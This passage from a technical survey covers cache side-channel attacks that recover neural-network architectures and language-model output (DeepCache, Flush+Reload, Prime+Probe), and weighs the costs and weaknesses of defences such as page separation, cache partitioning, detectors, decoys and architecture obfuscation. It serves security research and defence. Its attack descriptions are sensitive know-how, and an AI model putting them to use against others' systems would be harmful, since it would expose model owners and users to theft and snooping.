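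The attacker prepares by compiling many known layers and recording their cache patterns. One neural network learns to produce similar descriptions for recordings of the same layer, despite the noise, and another finds where each repetition begins. When the victim runs, the attacker matches each of its layers to the closest one in the prepared collection. Liu and colleagues used a collection of 372 layers from 30 public image networks, which excluded the two they attacked, VGG16 and ResNet18.

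| What the attacker recovered | ResNet18, TVM | VGG16, TVM | ResNet18, Glow | VGG16, Glow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer types, from L1 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 94.4% | 81.3% |
| Layer settings, from L1 | 96.2% | 89.5% | 71.9% | 87.5% |
| Layer types, from the last-level cache | 95.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Layer settings, from the last-level cache | 92.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These are strong results for an attack that shares no memory with the victim, but they come from only two networks. Each has about 20 layers, so one mistake about a layer's type changes the score by around five percentage points. The collection probably also helped, because it covered common public networks, and close relatives of the victims, such as VGG19, contain many layers of exactly the same size. If the collection lacked a layer's settings, the attack could at best match that layer to a similar one.

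Surprisingly, the attack did better on the last-level cache than on L1, even though the last-level cache is slower to measure. Liu and colleagues found that most of the errors with L1 came from layers that used almost every set, which left no recognisable pattern. A program uses the last-level cache only when it can't find its data in the smaller caches, so the pattern there may be sparser and easier to recognise. This is a better explanation than their suggestion that the last-level cache reveals more because it has more sets, since they monitored only 64 of them at a time and the L1 data cache also has 64.

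DeepCache compares layers' input and output sizes to rule out most of the ways they could be connected, though it doesn't recover the connections directly. Liu and colleagues' formula gives 22 million possible arrangements for a network with 21 layers, the number they count in VGG16, and 96 million for one with 23, as in ResNet18. After the attack, 16 remained for VGG16 and 80 for ResNet18.

Liu and colleagues present DeepCache as a threat to shared clouds, but they tested it on a desktop with an Intel Core i7. To measure the last-level cache, they used huge pages, which Zhao and colleagues found unavailable to customers on Cloud Run. Liu and colleagues also built on Prime+Scope. When Zhao and colleagues tried its method of building eviction sets without huge pages, it succeeded 98.5% of the time on a quiet machine and 3.2% of the time on Cloud Run. An attacker would need Zhao and colleagues'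 newer methods to try DeepCache there. At Cloud Run's noise level, an attacker watching 64 cache sets would also pick up more than 700 unrelated accesses every millisecond, and Liu and colleagues report no test under such conditions.

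## Defences and their costs

A defender can stop Flush+Reload by removing any one of the conditions it depends on. The shared memory page is usually the easiest to remove, but Prime+Probe works without one. Other defences let the attacker take measurements but are designed to make the resulting trace misleading.

### Separate copies and separate machines

Virtual machines stop sharing library code when the host stops merging identical memory pages, as public clouds generally have. The host then needs more memory. If 20 virtual machines on one host each load 400 MB of the same framework, merging can reduce the total from 8 GB to 400 MB. A host that stops merging loses that saving, along with the savings on everything else the machines have in common.

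Under a single operating system, each user can install a private copy of the framework that other users have no permission to read. This takes extra memory and disk space, and every copy has to be updated. It does not stop a malicious program running under the victim's own account. Building the library into the victim's program doesn't help, because an attacker can map the program file into its own memory, as Yarom and Falkner did with GnuPG. To prevent this, the victim's program would have to copy the library's code into private memory when it starts.

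The same measure works against the attacks on language models' embedding tables. If a program reads the model into private memory instead of mapping the file, the attacker has no shared row to monitor. One program needs about as much memory either way, but two programs running the same 16 GB model need 32 GB instead of sharing one 16 GB copy.

None of these defences stops Prime+Probe, because the attacker times only its own data. DeepCache used it to recover layers from standalone programs that shared no code with other programs. A dedicated host prevents both Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe attacks between customers because they no longer share a cache, but in Shao and colleagues' comparison, the cheapest dedicated hosts cost more than ten times as much as the serverless workloads.

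### Dividing or scrambling the cache

Cache partitioning gives each program its own part of the cache, so that one program can't push out another's lines. Page colouring does this in software. The 64 lines of a 4 KiB page normally go into 64 neighbouring cache sets, so in a cache with 1,024 sets, pages fall into 16 groups, called colours, that don't share any sets. If the operating system gives eight colours to each of two customers, neither can push out the other's lines, but each can use only half the cache.

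*Shedding Light on Static Partitioning Hypervisors for Arm-based Mixed-Criticality Systems* (2023) reports that cache colouring slowed programs by up to about 20%. The slowdown comes from the smaller cache and from having to use 4 KiB pages, since a larger page would span several colours. With small pages, the processor has to look up address translations more often.

Intel's Cache Allocation Technology divides the last-level cache in hardware. *A Novel Scheduling Framework Leveraging Hardware Cache Partitioning for Cache-Side-Channel Elimination* (2017) used it to split the 20 MB L3 cache of an Intel server processor between cloud customers. CATalyst, a research design from 2016, uses it to reserve a small area for sensitive pages, so an attacker can't evict them by filling the cache. CATalyst suits encryption code better than neural networks, whose weights may be far larger than the cache.

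Neither form of partitioning stops Flush+Reload by itself. Intel's feature limits where a program can place new lines, but the program can still read a line that is already in another part of the cache. Page colouring doesn't stop the attack either, because a shared page has the same colour for every program that uses it. A host that partitions its cache against Prime+Probe therefore also needs separate pages to stop Flush+Reload.

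Randomised caches scramble the rule that assigns addresses to sets, which makes it hard for a Prime+Probe attacker to find the victim's set. Scrambling alone does not stop Flush+Reload, although Mohammadi and colleagues write that it does, because a shared line is quick to read wherever it is in the cache. ScatterCache, a processor design from 2019, also includes the program's security domain in the rule. Two domains that share a page in memory then get separate copies of its lines in the cache, so the attacker can no longer detect the victim's reads by timing its own.

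Mohammadi and colleagues say that partitioning lowers performance on shared systems and that randomisation causes a moderate slowdown, but they give no figures. In 2018, Hong and colleagues wrote that page colouring and locked cache pages were optional or not widely used because they reduced performance. In 2026, Weiss and colleagues found that such defences were still generally not enabled on personal computers, because of limited support and the overhead of running them.

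### Restricting the flush instruction and the clock

x86 processors run the flush instruction without notifying the operating system, so blocking it would require a change to the hardware. The attacker could then fall back on the slower and less reliable Evict+Reload.

Timers are easier to restrict, but attackers can also replace them more easily. On one of Rauscher and colleagues' processors, a memory read takes 124 cycles longer than a cache hit, or about 40 nanoseconds at 3 GHz. A clock that ticks once per microsecond is too coarse to show that difference in a single read, but an attacker can build a finer clock by running a second thread that only counts. Some contention attacks don't use timing at all. *A Tale of Unrealized Hope* (Kosasih, 2023) cites variants that detect evictions through the processor's performance counters or through aborted transactions, which are groups of memory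 operations that the processor cancels.

### Detecting an attack

Performance counters record events such as cache misses, and a monitoring program can check them for signs of an attack. Some detectors compare the counts with those of known attacks, so they tend to miss new ones. Others look for departures from normal behaviour, so they may raise an alarm when a harmless program changes what it does.

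False alarms matter because a detector makes many decisions. If it checks a server once per second and is wrong about harmless activity 0.1% of the time, it will raise about 86 false alarms a day. *Flush+Flush* had to adjust its cache counts for other processor activity to avoid classifying two harmless workloads as malicious. Kosasih cites work showing that variations of only 1% to 5% in counter values can make such detectors perform poorly, and the counters can also count events from other programs on the same core.

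Kosasih reviewed 48 papers on detecting cache attacks with counters and found recurring flaws in how they tested accuracy, overhead, speed and the attacker's abilities. He then hid attacks behind the behaviour of ordinary programs. These attacks stole data without alerting two publicly available detectors. They also evaded a detector he had built himself, which had caught every standard demonstration attack.

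The attacker can also avoid causing the events that a detector counts. The Flush+Flush technique never reads the monitored line, and *Software-based Microarchitectural Attacks* (2017) concludes that counters can't feasibly detect an attack that causes no cache misses and very few cache references. Attackers can also extract less data in each run. Kosasih describes an attack by Jiang and colleagues on Intel's protected enclaves that leaked as little as one bit of a secret per run. Existing detectors could catch it only by accepting many false alarms.

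An attacker could spread the monitoring over several queries, because a neural network's architecture stays the same from one inference to the next. One query could be used to monitor convolutions and another to monitor pooling layers. Mohammadi and colleagues note that most detection research has used encryption programs as the victims, so there is little evidence on how well detectors work alongside a neural network, which also uses the cache heavily.

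### Decoys beside ResNet50

Framework-level defences leave the shared page in place and change what the attacker sees on it. In 2018, Hong and colleagues ran ResNet50 while a second program trained a tiny network on the same computer. Both programs called the same TensorFlow functions, so calls from both appeared in the same trace. The table gives the average counts.

| Layers in the decoy | Convolutions | ReLUs | Merges | Total error | Seconds |
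|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoy | 54.5 | 48.9 | 16.0 | 2.9 | 17.88 |
| One convolution | 368.75 | 47.05 | 687.75 | 1,282.40 | 23.79 |
| One convolution, one ReLU | 360.00 | 394.00 | 675.95 | 1,612.05 | 23.85 |
| Two convolutions, two ReLUs, one merge | 414.55 | 715.10 | 782.25 | 2,211.25 | 26.26 |

The decoys made ResNet50 33% to 47% slower. Hong and colleagues report an increase of 5.91 to 8.38 seconds per inference, from 17.88 seconds without decoys, but it isn't clear that 17.88 seconds is the time for one inference. The counts in the "no decoy" row are averages over ten consecutive queries, so the time may cover all ten, or about 1.8 seconds each. The monitored calls would then have come about a hundredth of a second apart, not a tenth. But the paper later compares the same 17.88 seconds with a test that used single queries. The percentages hold either way, provided that the runs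 with and without decoys covered the same number of queries.

The total error overstates the protection from this defence, which Hong and colleagues call "exceedingly effective". The decoys had no pooling or fully connected layers, so the counts of those layers stayed almost exactly right. ResNet50 has one max pooling, one average pooling and one fully connected layer, and only the three ResNets among the 13 networks in the study have that combination. With the simplest decoy, the ReLU count also stayed close to ResNet50's true 49, and no other network in the study has between 37 and 75. An attacker who ignored the inflated counts could therefore still have identified ResNet50. Hong and colleagues did not rerun their fingerprinting test with the decoys active.

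They also argue that a defender can choose which counts to inflate. The results support this for ReLUs but not for merges, whose count rose by more than 650 even when the decoy had no merge layer. Training the decoy probably ran the same general arithmetic code that seems to have inflated the merge counts for the larger ResNets.

### Rearranging ResNet50

Hong and colleagues' other defence changes the victim network itself. A skip connection gives data two routes, one through a block and one around it, so three blocks in a row have 2³ = 8 routes. The researchers "unravelled" the first three of ResNet50's 16 blocks by computing these routes separately, which turned three block computations into seven.

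DeepRecon then counted an average of 64.8 convolutions, compared with 53 in the original network. The total error rose to 29 out of 173 (the paper's text gives 28), and the time rose by 34%, to 24.03 seconds. Most of these "errors" were probably accurate observations, because the rearranged network does run more convolutions. The defence relies on the attacker not knowing about the rearrangement.

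The other 13 blocks remained visible, and hiding them the same way would take much more computation. Unravelling n blocks together takes 2ⁿ − 1 block computations, which is 7 for three blocks but 65,535 for all 16. A defender could instead unravel them in groups of three, but each group would still take seven computations rather than three.

### Random changes and repeated queries

In their 2020 paper, Hong and colleagues discuss four ways to protect a framework against their attack on unfamiliar networks. They measured none of them and raise objections to each.

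The first proposed defence is to pad the matrices with a random number of zeros and trim the results afterwards. The layer still computes the right answer, but a single timing measurement would usually give the wrong size. Hong and colleagues point out that an attacker who observes many queries can cancel out the random part. Suppose a matrix has 144 columns and the software adds between 0 and 16 more, with each number equally likely. The chance of adding none is 1 in 17, so after 50 queries there is a 95% chance that the smallest size the attacker has recorded is the true one. A defender could avoid this by choosing the padding once and keeping it, because every measurement would then give the padded size.

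The second defence adds layers that pass their input through unchanged, or branches whose results the network never uses. Hong and colleagues expect a few of these to add only hours to the reconstruction. Adding many would delay the attacker more but also slow every inference.

Shuffling the order of operations works only where a network allows more than one order. VGG16 is a single chain, so its operations have only one possible order. In a ResNet50 residual block with a convolution on the skip connection, that convolution can run before, between or after the other three, which gives four positions. The network has four such blocks, so its convolutions have 4⁴ = 256 possible orders. An attacker who knows the ResNet design would recognise them all. Shuffling should do more for networks with many branches, where Hong and colleagues expect the number of candidates to grow exponentially. However,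 the software must then keep more intermediate results in memory.

The last proposal is to run decoy networks in parallel. The attacker could pick out the victim's recurring sequence over many queries, using the method that found ProxylessNAS-CPU's blocks. But if the decoys also repeated their own sequences, the attacker would have several networks to choose from.

### Attackers who learn the disguise

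Later researchers tested disguises against an attacker who knows about them. *NeuroUnlock* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2022) attacks NeurObfuscator, a tool that splits layers, adds layers and makes other changes that leave a network's output the same. NeurObfuscator searches for the changes that most confuse a side-channel attacker without slowing the network beyond a set limit. For one ResNet-18, it raised the attacker's layer error rate to about 3 while adding 5% to the running time. Ahmadi and colleagues consider a network safe when this rate is close to 1 or higher.

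The attacker uses a copy of the disguising tool on 2,000 random networks, records how they run, and trains a translation model to turn the disguised sequence of layers back into the original. On 200 new networks, this cut the error rate by an average of 52%. That does not always defeat the disguise, since an error of 3 would fall only to about 1.4. But the recovered networks were good enough to be useful. After training, they were only 1.4% less accurate than the originals, and adversarial examples built on them succeeded 51.7% more often than those built on the disguised versions.

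The tool's weakness was that it tended to disguise similar networks in similar ways. Ahmadi and colleagues' own defence, ReDLock, chooses the changes at random, which made the translation attacker's error rate 2.16 times as high. Adding random noise of 5% to 30% to the measurements did much less, raising the error rate of an earlier attack from 0.08 to 0.16.

These results don't directly measure how well a Flush+Reload attacker would do. Ahmadi and colleagues used a GPU profiler with privileged access, which reports the time, memory traffic and cache performance of every operation. A Flush+Reload trace contains less information, so the disguise might be harder to undo with one.

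Zhou, Ren and Xu (2022), in *ObfuNAS*, question the use of layer errors to measure protection, because an attacker who copies a disguised architecture may still get a good one. In their example, the victim network was 77.2% accurate on CIFAR-10, but a network with the disguised architecture, trained from scratch, reached 93.02%. The victim was unusually inaccurate, but the objection also applies to better networks.

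Zhou and colleagues therefore search for disguises that are hard to train. One of their changes adds a branch and multiplies its output by zero, so the branch has no effect on the owner's network. A thief who sees only the architecture will train the branch along with everything else. The best disguises lowered the thief's accuracy by up to 2.6% and increased the arithmetic by 14%. The test is demanding in one respect, because Zhou and colleagues assume that the thief copies the disguised architecture perfectly. But unlike Ahmadi and colleagues' attacker, their thief does not try to undo the disguise.

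*DNN-Alias* (2023) instead proposes making every layer produce a similar trace, so that an attacker can't tell one layer type from another. The method splits and adds layers until they look alike, while keeping the slowdown within a limit the owner sets. In tests on 700 random networks running on GPUs, existing attacks could not recover the original architectures accurately. Like the GnuPG repair, the method aims to remove the differences that make a trace informative rather than hide them with noise.

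### Protecting a language model's text

Most of the defences that Weiss and colleagues discuss affect only the Prime+Probe part of their detokenization attack, which narrows down the token, and not the Flush+Reload part, which detects when decoding begins.

| Defence | Detecting that decoding has begun | Narrowing down the token | Attacks on a shared embedding table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the decode table | Still works | Fails until the attacker prepares again | Still work |
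| Restart the program | Still works | Fails until the attacker prepares again | Still work |
| Switch off SMT | Still works | Fails | Still work |
| Keep the tokenizer's code in private memory | Fails | Loses its timing signal | Still work |
| Keep the model in private memory | Still works | Still works | Fail |

Weiss and colleagues object that after a shuffle or a restart, the attacker can measure again. This takes about six minutes with requests designed for the purpose and about three hours with ordinary conversation. Restarting the program every hour would therefore stop the slower, less conspicuous method but not the faster one.

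The attacker also has to train the models that reconstruct text, which took Weiss and colleagues up to four days. This delay gives the victim little protection, because the attacker can record traces now and train later. A password on the local service would hinder the measurements, as long as the attacker's program couldn't read the password.

Switching off SMT keeps the attacker off the victim's core and so out of its L1 cache. Weiss and colleagues tried attacking through the last-level cache instead, but found it impractical because the attacker would have to check too many sets in the short time that decoding takes. They cite a performance loss of 25% to 35% from switching SMT off, although Ehtesabi and colleagues' computing centre lost almost none. The loss depends on what else the computer runs. Linux also has a scheduling feature that can leave SMT on but let only programs in the same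 trusted group share a core at the same time.

Even without SMT, the Flush+Reload signal would still reveal the length and pace of a reply, which private library code would hide too.

Software could also remove the leak by reading every entry in the decode table for each token and keeping only the one it needs. If the table had 128,000 entries of 32 bytes, each containing its token's text, this would mean reading about 4 MB per token. At 10 GB per second, that would take 0.4 milliseconds, a small addition to the 10 to 30 milliseconds that Weiss and colleagues treat as typical between tokens. They do not test this defence.
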